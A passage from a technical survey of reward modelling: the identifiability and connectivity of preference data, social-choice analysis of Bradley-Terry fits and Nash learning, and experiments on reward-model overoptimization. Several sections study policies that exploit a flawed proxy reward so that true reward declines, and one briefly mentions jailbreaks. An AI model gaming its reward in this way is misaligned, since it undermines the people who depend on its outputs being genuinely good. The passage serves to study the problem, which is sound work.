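accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity).

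The complexity term increases with the flexibility of the reward model and typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. D is a constant with no stated value, so the bound shows which factors matter but can't be used to calculate how many comparisons a developer needs to have labeled. The bound assumes that the data follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward model can express the true scores.

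Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the scores across the test responses. For any two candidate sets of scores that differ by more than a constant, we can divide the mean squared difference between their score gaps on the training pairs by the variance, over the test responses, of the difference between their scores. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. It is low when two sets of scores give nearly the same gap for every training pair, but the difference between them still varies a lot across the test responses.

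When each response has its own free score, the comparisons form a graph, with responses as points and compared pairs as lines. Connectivity then equals the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. The Laplacian has each response's total share of comparisons on the diagonal and minus each pair's share elsewhere. For four responses and a uniform test distribution, the formula gives the following values.

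| Share of comparisons | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| A with B 50%, C with D 50% | 0 |
| A with B 49.5%, C with D 49.5%, B with C 1% | 0.04 |
| A with B, B with C, C with D, a third each | 0.78 |
| All six pairs, a sixth each | 2.67 |

In the second row, all the information about how A and B compare with C and D comes from 1% of the comparisons. The error term in the bound is 67 times as large as in the last row, although the total number of labels is the same.

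Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data with 16 items. The true scores came from a known function, a small neural network with outputs between −1 and 1. Spacing these scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, but the advantage shrank with more data.

Changing which items appeared as rejected responses changed the connectivity. It was about 4.0 when rejected items leaned slightly towards low scores, 0.03 when they came almost entirely from the bottom of the ranking, and 0.006 when they came almost entirely from the top. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

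Large reward gaps are especially hard to estimate. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted to enough comparisons recovers reward differences, but their error bound grows when preferences are close to certain. Raising a preference probability by half a percentage point changes the gap by 0.02 near an even split, but by 0.70 when going from 99% to 99.5%. When judges almost always agree, the order is clear but the size of the gap remains uncertain, which is a problem for the exponential tilt.

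### A controlled test of misspecification

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the projection theorem on preferences altered to violate the Bradley-Terry model. They picked sets of three responses and slightly raised the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Every response gained as many wins as it lost, so the best-fitting scores stayed the same, but they no longer reproduced the preference probabilities. They then fitted reward models to the original and altered data.

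| Triplets | Score error, model holds | Score error, model fails | Probability error, model holds | Probability error, model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

Score error is the root-mean-square distance from the original scores, and probability error is the average absolute error in the preference probabilities. With 131,072 triplets, the fit recovered the scores about as accurately from the altered data as from the original data, but the probability error was 0.066 for the altered data and 0.028 for the original. This matches the theorem and shows that a fit can recover the scores without recovering the probabilities. It doesn't show that misspecification generally preserves the scores, because the researchers designed this alteration to preserve them.

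### Four preference datasets

In their last experiment, Pukdee and colleagues used real data. For each of four public datasets, they trained a linear scoring layer on fixed text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons. All four reward models ordered the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following. A stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the correct order for each pair.

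| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but outperformed both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to SHP's higher connectivity. Those two datasets emphasise safety, so they cover fewer of the distinctions that matter in the test. UltraFeedback performed best, with the largest margin and fairly high connectivity.

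The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish it. HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, yet its accuracy was no better. The margins also come from the fitted rewards rather than the true rewards that the theorem concerns.

The connectivity figures also look doubtful. By definition, connectivity is 1 when training and test comparisons come from the same distribution, but the figure for UltraFeedback against its own test set is 0.0009. The calculation depends on the worst direction among thousands in the text representation, so sampling noise may account for much of the gap. A simpler explanation for the ranking is that training data resembling the test data works better.

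### What unlimited data cannot settle

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine the additive constant in that prompt's scores, but neither the exponential tilt nor best-of-n needs it. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. They would also tend to involve larger score gaps, which judges order more reliably. But a judge would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a mediocre proof, and it is unclear whether one scale covers both.

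The other, more serious gap in the data occurs when the responses to a prompt fall into groups with no comparisons between them. Each group then has its own undetermined constant, so we can't tell from the data whether a response in one group is better than one in another. A response that judges never compare with any other is a group by itself.

In a typical reward-modelling dataset for language models, each response appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, on which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. If each response had its own free score, the reward-modelling data would have no best fit, because raising the winner's score always lowers the loss. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) describes the same failure in sports rankings, and Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results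 for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, derive conditions under which a best fit exists for any pattern of comparisons.

Reward models produce an order for such data only because the network gives similar scores to texts with similar features. If judges preferred the clearer of two answers about tax, the model may also give higher scores to clearer answers about medicine. That is often reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about the features that more judgements on the same pairs would not test. A strongly tilted policy can also move towards kinds of response that are rare in the comparison data, where the ordering depends almost entirely on this assumption.

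## What the fit returns when people disagree or preferences cycle

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between judges as random error around one true score. But judges may disagree because they want different things from an answer, and then there is no single true score to recover, though training still produces one score per response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the fit then works like an election, because it turns conflicting preferences into a single order. The fit follows a rule that is already known in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, and that has many known weaknesses.

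### Ranking by average win rate

Suppose that judges compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. As before, the best fit matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ p(y, y'),

where p(y, y') is the preference probability and both sums run over the other responses. If we add 1/2 to each side, as if every response also met itself and tied, all responses face the same opponents. A response with a higher score then has a higher total on the left, and therefore on the right as well.

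Apart from the added 1/2, that total is proportional to the response's *Borda score*, the average probability that a judge prefers it to another response. The fit therefore ranks responses by Borda score, even when no set of scores can reproduce the preference probabilities. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the corresponding election rule in the 18th century. Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

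Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it independently, as did Ford in 1957. This early work assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They add a small penalty on large scores because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. The penalty doesn't change the ranking, since it only adds another increasing function of r(y) to the left side.

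A response can earn a high Borda score by being acceptable to nearly everyone, even if few people like it best. Halpern and colleagues repeat the usual complaint that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### Five people and three responses

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which the rule overrides a majority. Three people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two people rank them B, C, A. A therefore beats each rival 60% to 40%. But if each person judges every pair, A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2. With C's score set to 0, the best fit gives A 1.24 and B 1.55.

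| Comparison | Share of people who agree | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

If the base policy gives the three responses equal probability, a tilt at λ = 5 makes B about 4.6 times as likely as A. The tilted policy returns B 82% of the time and A 18%, although most people prefer A.

B comes first only because C is included. All five people prefer B to C, but only three prefer A to C, so comparisons with C give B five wins and A three. With A and B alone, the fit would put A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A also comes first if C is included but nobody compares it with B, and B and C then tie 0.41 behind. B overtakes A once comparisons of B with C are more than a third as common as comparisons of each of the other two pairs. So the same five people can put either A or B first, depending on how often the developers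 show them each pair.

Near-copies have a similar effect. If the developers add three rewordings of A and judges are evenly split between the versions, each version of A is expected to win 2.7 comparisons per round and B 2.6, so A comes first. Language models produce many such rewordings, and how many reach the judges depends mostly on chance in sampling.

Developers often collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority choice. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is the Copeland rule, and A comes first again. But a 60% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, so the fit loses information about the size of the gaps between responses, which the exponential tilt uses.

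Judges who know the rule can also exploit it, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If two of A's three supporters falsely say they prefer C to B, B's wins fall from 7 to 5, and A comes first with 6. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed taking the median of several fits, which removes most of the incentive to lie.

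### When preferences cycle

In the five-person example, one response beats every rival by majority, which makes it a *Condorcet winner*. Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three people rank the responses, from best to worst, A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

No scores can reproduce these probabilities, because score differences around a loop always add up to zero, while the log-odds around this loop add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) makes this point about the same cycle. Any strict ranking puts some response above another that two thirds of people prefer to it. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the fit gives the three responses the same score and predicts an even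 split for every pair. The tilt then leaves their relative probabilities the same as under the base policy.

That tie is easily broken. If judges compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the best fit puts A 0.13 ahead of C and C 0.13 ahead of B. From equal base probabilities, the policy at λ = 10 then returns A 75% of the time, C 20% and B 5%. People's preferences haven't changed, and two thirds of people still prefer C to A. Random noise in training can break the tie in the same way. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real preferences cycle, which has to be measured.

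### What pairwise choices leave out

We can't tell from the rankings alone whether A was the right answer in the five-person example. Suppose each person gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last. Average utility is then 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, so B, the Borda winner, also has the highest average utility. Now suppose A's supporters value the responses at 1, 0.1 and 0, while the other two people value B, C and A at 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The rankings are the same, but A now averages 0.92 and B only 0.46.

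Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, mood or instructions. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and prefer other content by 0.05 units of utility, while the other 20% gain 1 unit from reading about the grant. Including the grant information raises average utility by 0.16. But if people always choose what they prefer, the information loses 80% of comparisons, and its fitted score is 1.39 below that of the other content. A tilt at λ = 5 multiplies the odds against the grant information by about 1,000.

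Noise in people's choices gives some information about how strongly they feel, because someone who cares a lot chooses more consistently than someone who hardly cares. But it isn't enough to recover the average score difference once developers pool the answers. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own scores. A quarter of them score response y above y' by 5, and the rest score it below y' by 0.68. The first group chooses y 99% of the time and the second 34% of the time, so the overall split is even. A population with no preference would produce the same data, but its average score difference would be zero, compared with 0.74 in favour of y in this population. Halpern and colleagues note that only a linear link between score gaps and preference probabilities would avoid this problem. Developers could instead ask for numerical ratings, since least-squares regression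 on ratings recovers the average, but Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggle to give consistent ratings.

Pooled pairwise comparisons also don't show which types of people are in the population. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Nobody ranks B last in the first population, and nobody ranks A last in the second, so a developer who wants to avoid giving anyone their worst option can't tell from the pooled comparisons which response to choose.

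Two answers from the same person are enough to distinguish these groups, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first group, but prefers C to B in the second. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of types if preferences have a simple enough structure, and that asking for the best of three responses can do nearly as much. Judges often answer many questions, so recording who gave each answer preserves information that pooling loses.

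Comparisons can fail to identify the strategy with the highest average utility even when every judge agrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats prompts as voters. Suppose a model can't tell three kinds of question apart and must use one strategy for all of them. One strategy has a utility of 1 on the first two kinds and 0 on the third. A second has 0, 0 and 1, and a third, more cautious strategy has 0.9 on each. The cautious strategy has the highest total, 2.7 against 2 for the first, but it isn't the best on any question. Borda gives the first strategy 4 points and the cautious one 3. Zhao and colleagues suspect that relying on comparisons penalises habits such as double-checking, which slightly reduce utility on easy problems but prevent wrong answers on hard ones. They prove that for any method that uses only comparisons, the best achievable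 average utility can exceed the method's by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. The proof relies on the model being unable to distinguish some prompts that need different strategies, so the result matters less for a model that can.

### What a restricted reward model loses

An unrestricted fit never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers X to Y, then X does at least as well as Y against every other response and beats Y itself, so X has the higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee fails for linear reward models, which compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features.

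In a small example, responses differ in two features, formality and length. For 70% of people, a unit of formality is worth 1 and a unit of length is worth 2. For the other 30%, they are worth −1 and −0.5. Everyone compares every pair of responses and always picks the one they value more.

| Response | Formality | Length | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
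| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Formal | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Long | 0 | 5 | 10 | −2.5 | 1.05 |

Everyone prefers X to Y. The majority likes the extra length more than it misses the formality, and the minority likes the lower formality more than it minds the length. But the fit ranks Y above X. The very long response wins 70% of its comparisons, which gives it a score of only about 1. That score is spread over five units of length, so the weight on length is 0.21 per unit. The formal response also wins most of its comparisons, but its whole score comes from one unit of formality, so the weight on formality is 0.54. X has 0.1 more length and 0.1 less formality than Y, so these weights give X the lower score.

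Ge and colleagues prove that such cases exist for the logistic loss and for a broad family of other convex losses. The fit also violates what they call *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires it to return an order that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever a linear model can express one. In the example, a linear model can express the majority's ranking, but the fit doesn't return it. The reversal is small here, since at λ = 10 it multiplies the odds of Y over X by only 1.4. Real reward models usually train their features along with the final weights, but Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the failure result to richer models.

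More features would fix this example, but Dong and colleagues argue that richer features have a drawback. They divide a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond what the true preference probabilities would give, into two parts. The first is the information lost when the features make different responses look identical. The second is the misfit that remains because no scores reproduce the preferences among the responses that the features distinguish. In the three-way cycle, a feature that merges A and C hides the cycle, because B then beats the merged pair exactly half the time, and all the excess loss comes from lost information. If the features separate the three responses, the total excess loss is the same, but all of it comes from misfit.

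The experiments used artificial data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Richer features that preserve all the old distinctions can't raise the best possible loss, because the model can still make the same predictions as before. The increase in the total must therefore come from limited data or imperfect fitting.

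### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Scores put responses in an order, so one way to handle cycles is to avoid using scores. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats. A random judge prefers a response drawn from the lottery to one drawn from any other distribution at least half of the time. Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965. A maximal lottery always exists because it is an optimal strategy in a two-player game where the player with the preferred response wins.

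If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always returns it, so it returns A in the five-person example. In the symmetric three-way cycle, it returns each response a third of the time. In an uneven cycle where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, the lottery returns A 25% of the time, B 25% and C 50%. A has the highest Borda score, but a policy that returned A often would lose to one that returned C.

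*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy towards such a lottery. The policy plays against versions of itself, and a preference model that takes two responses at once decides who wins. In practice each player also pays a KL penalty for moving away from the base policy. Against a fixed opponent, the objective is an ordinary KL-penalised reward, with a response's probability of beating the opponent as its reward. The solution is therefore still an exponential tilt,

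π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(λ × probability that y beats a response from π).

The reward now depends on the policy, so training has to find a policy that is consistent with the reward it produces. With equal base probabilities, the five-person example gives A 49%, B 40% and C 11% at λ = 5, and A rises to 98.7% at λ = 50. As C disappears from the policy's outputs, B's wins over C stop adding to its reward. This is the main practical difference from a Bradley-Terry fit, which keeps counting wins over whatever responses were in the original comparisons.

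Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that in controlled experiments, models trained this way followed majorities and handled cycles better than standard RLHF did. The method takes more computation, because training must generate an opponent's responses and judge pairs, and because finding an equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward. It also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. In the college example, a strong tilt would still drop the information about grants, since 80% of users prefer other content. Although exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change it, however close they are to the original.

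### The dispute over distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a method can lose when its only data are comparisons. In their model, users have utilities between 0 and 1, and each user prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η measures how reliably users' choices follow their utilities. (They write β for η, which is a property of the users and is unrelated to λ.) *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. Any limit on the KL divergence also applies to the best policy.

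Their first result is that some distortion is unavoidable. With one comparison per user, even unlimited data can't guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)).

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Largest share of the best average utility that a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 39% |
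| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 20% |

More reliable choices make the problem worse, because they show which response a person prefers but not by how much. At η = 5, suppose that 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from response y and nothing from x, while the rest get 0.01 from x and nothing from y. The larger group is nearly indifferent and chooses almost at random, and the overall split is even, although y is worth 2.5 times as much on average. If x and y are swapped, the data stay the same but x becomes the better response. Choosing between the two at random would reduce the loss, but randomising hardly helps when there are many responses and any one of them could be the valuable one.

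The second result compares the two methods.

| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on KL divergence | About η/2 | At least about η, at most a multiple of η² |
| Limited KL divergence | About η/2 | Can grow exponentially with η |

Nash learning thus achieves the best possible guarantee for large η, whatever the base policy and however strict the limit. RLHF's exponential figure applies when the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same pool. If they are related, RLHF's distortion has no bound that depends on η alone. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. These results all concern a single prompt, unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

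*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, argues that the exponential growth isn't a basic property of RLHF. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analyses RLHF with rewards clipped to a fixed range, and attributes the large losses to a mismatch between the base policy and the pool of responses that judges compare. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the base policy and in the pool. In what the paper calls a representative regime, the distortion is proportional to ηB, apart from logarithmic factors. If the pool and the base policy are the same, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of η, which is the best possible rate.

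In the five-person example, the fit's top-ranked response depends on the pool. With independent draws, B comes first only if C makes up more than 20% of the pool. Suppose the base policy produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. A then has the higher win rate against the base policy's outputs, 55.5% to B's 50.5%. But if the developers collect comparisons from a pool with equal shares of the three, the fit ranks B first because B beats C, which the policy seldom produces.

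The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues show how badly RLHF can do under a KL limit when the comparisons need not come from the base policy, and the reply shows that collecting them from the base policy, with clipping, removes the exponential part. Developers who sample both responses from their own base policy are close to the case the reply covers, while those who reuse comparisons between other models' responses may be far from it. The reply's guarantee has an unspecified constant, so Nash learning could still be several times better in the worst case. Neither paper shows that typical populations come near the worst case.

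### Other remedies and what they cost

Changing the weights in the Bradley-Terry loss is the easiest alternative to implement, because the rest of the training procedure stays the same. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found weights that restore both respect for unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Halpern and colleagues describe a scheme by Procaccia and colleagues for handling near-copies, which weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten rewordings of one answer then share roughly the weight that a single version would have had. Developers must first choose a numerical measure of similarity between texts, and the guarantee depends on the quality of that measure.

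Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule for linear models that satisfies both of their conditions. It is a version of the Copeland rule that never reverses a unanimous preference. They also show that no linear rule based only on majority verdicts can always respect unanimity, so their method also needs data on which preferences are unanimous. Its output is a ranking in which the sizes of the gaps have no meaning, so it is better suited to best-of-n than to the exponential tilt.

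Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the scores but estimate a distribution of them for each response, so that a wide spread can reveal hidden context. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where judges assessed helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in another. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used, but the method detected the conflict. Penalising responses with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to prefer the harmful answers elicited by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But this penalty isn't always an improvement. In the college example, information about grants divides users, so the penalty would suppress it further. Estimating the spread also requires assumptions about how preferences carry over from one response to another, since an even split on a single pair may mean indifference or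 strong disagreement.

Another option is to fit several reward models, either one for each group of judges or a set that together reproduces the pooled preferences. The system can then show several answers or follow the preferences of the user it is serving. In the college example, it could give information about grants to the students who need it, but it would have to learn each user's income or a proxy for it. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to each user can narrow what that user sees and reinforce existing views.

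## Experiments with a known true reward

To see whether optimising a proxy helps or harms, researchers need the true reward of the policy's outputs. Human judgements are an expensive way to estimate it, because detecting small differences in quality takes many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a large reward model, the *gold* model, whose score counts as the true reward by definition. They used the gold model to label comparisons, trained a smaller proxy on the labels, and optimised a policy against the proxy while recording both scores.

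### What the design isolates

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from the policy and always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for validation.

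With these labels, judges never disagree or make mistakes, so any gap between proxy and gold reward must come from too few comparisons, a proxy too small to reproduce the gold score, or outputs unlike those in the data.

However, the design leaves out most of the problems in the previous section. The gold model gives each response one score, so its preferences contain no cycles, no hidden groups and no conflict between a majority and the average user. The experiments also can't show what happens when labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation. They also mention that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same texts, the gold score won't fall where people's opinion of them would, so the experiments may understate the damage.

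### How the gold reward rises and falls

In the theory with normal errors, the gain in true reward is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues accordingly wrote their curves in terms of d = √KL. For a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the following formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. In both formulas the gain rises to a peak and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For each method, the shape around the peak is the same whatever the coefficients are.

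| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain under best-of-n | Share of the peak gain under reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the best divergence loses less true reward than going to twice the best divergence. For best-of-n, if the peak is at n = 100, the gain predicted by the formula doesn't return to zero until n is about 5 million.

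Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends it to direct preference optimisation and related methods, where it predicted win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Penalising length during training didn't remove the decline.

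Independent, normally distributed errors can explain the term with *a* but not the decline. Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline occurs because the policy leaves the region covered by the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

### Divergence and the KL penalty

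Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold reward and to go past it. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas that of best-of-n grows with log n. A policy can also drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

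Most of these training runs had no KL penalty, which corresponds to infinite λ. The curves therefore describe policies at successive stages of training towards the highest proxy reward, rather than exponential tilts of increasing strength. In a separate set of runs with various penalties, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, consistent with the theory of the tilt, but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, the tilt's optimality under the proxy is of little practical use, and the choice of where to stop training matters much more.

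### Model size and data

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in true reward and slower declines afterward. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fit all sizes, and only *b* fell as the proxy grew.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, a trend could easily have gone unnoticed.

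More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference to the gold reward, but training on the same comparisons four times made none.

### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose such a formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation s, and derive two upper bounds on the gain.

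One ceiling comes from the divergence. A policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most s√(2K), which is what a tilt by the true reward achieves in the normal case. The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing distinguishes the remaining responses from the average. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the top one of about 2pM informative candidates. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Together,

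gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A simple scheme comes close to this ceiling. It compares every pair among √(2M) responses, ranks the responses by their share of wins, and chooses the best relevant one that the divergence limit allows. Since the logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, the scheme falls short of the ceiling by a factor of about √2 when both K and the data are large. The same growth rate holds when labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

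Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1 and no limit on divergence, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The theory also suggests increasing K in proportion to log M, or by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. For best-of-n, this means increasing n in proportion to M.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies built on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts and formed 300 separate pairs of responses for each. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For evaluation, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, all from the same base policy. At each value of M, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192, then fitted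 straight lines to these maxima against several functions of M.

They repeated the analysis with the exponential tilt, treating the 8,192 responses to each prompt as equally likely under the base policy. This gives the tilt's exact gold reward and divergence on that pool without a training run, which might fall short of the optimum. The table shows R², the share of variation in peak gold reward that each function explained, for the smallest proxy.

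| Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher gold score | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Always the higher gold score | Exponential tilt | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| Bradley-Terry noise | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| Bradley-Terry noise | Exponential tilt | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |

The two methods gave nearly identical results, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on how the policy uses the proxy. The results cover only the part of the tilt that can be observed in a sample, because reweighting 8,192 responses can't move the distribution more than about 9 nats from equal weights. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

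The evidence for the square root is much weaker than the evidence for a logarithm. √(log M) and log M are almost linearly related across the tested range (R² = 0.998), so the fits are unlikely to separate them clearly. They don't for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. The square root has a statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The choice makes little difference for most planning purposes.

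The theory also fits the experiment more loosely than the high R² suggests. None of the evaluated responses had appeared in a comparison, and the theory predicts no gain from such responses. The gain came from the network generalising from old prompts to new ones, which the theory reduces to the constant p. The datasets grew by adding prompts, starting with two, so the law may describe the value of varied prompts rather than the value of comparisons. Each peak was also the highest gold-model score on the evaluation prompts, and a developer wouldn't have the gold model.

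The early rise with √K matches the 2022 curves. The smooth trend starting at 600 comparisons doesn't match the earlier threshold of about 2,000, perhaps because the newer proxies began as much stronger language models. The law doesn't explain the decline after the peak. Its proof assumes that the proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, so the policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, and further optimisation can't lower either. A real proxy lacks this property. The law therefore describes how high the peak can be, while the 2022 coefficient b describes how quickly the gain disappears when a policy is optimised against a flawed proxy.

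### Repeated rounds and ensembles

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and a fresh proxy restores the original coefficients each time, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d (a − b log d + b log k).

The extra term, b d log k, grows slowly. A second round adds 0.69 b d, a third adds 0.41 b d and a fourth adds 0.29 b d.

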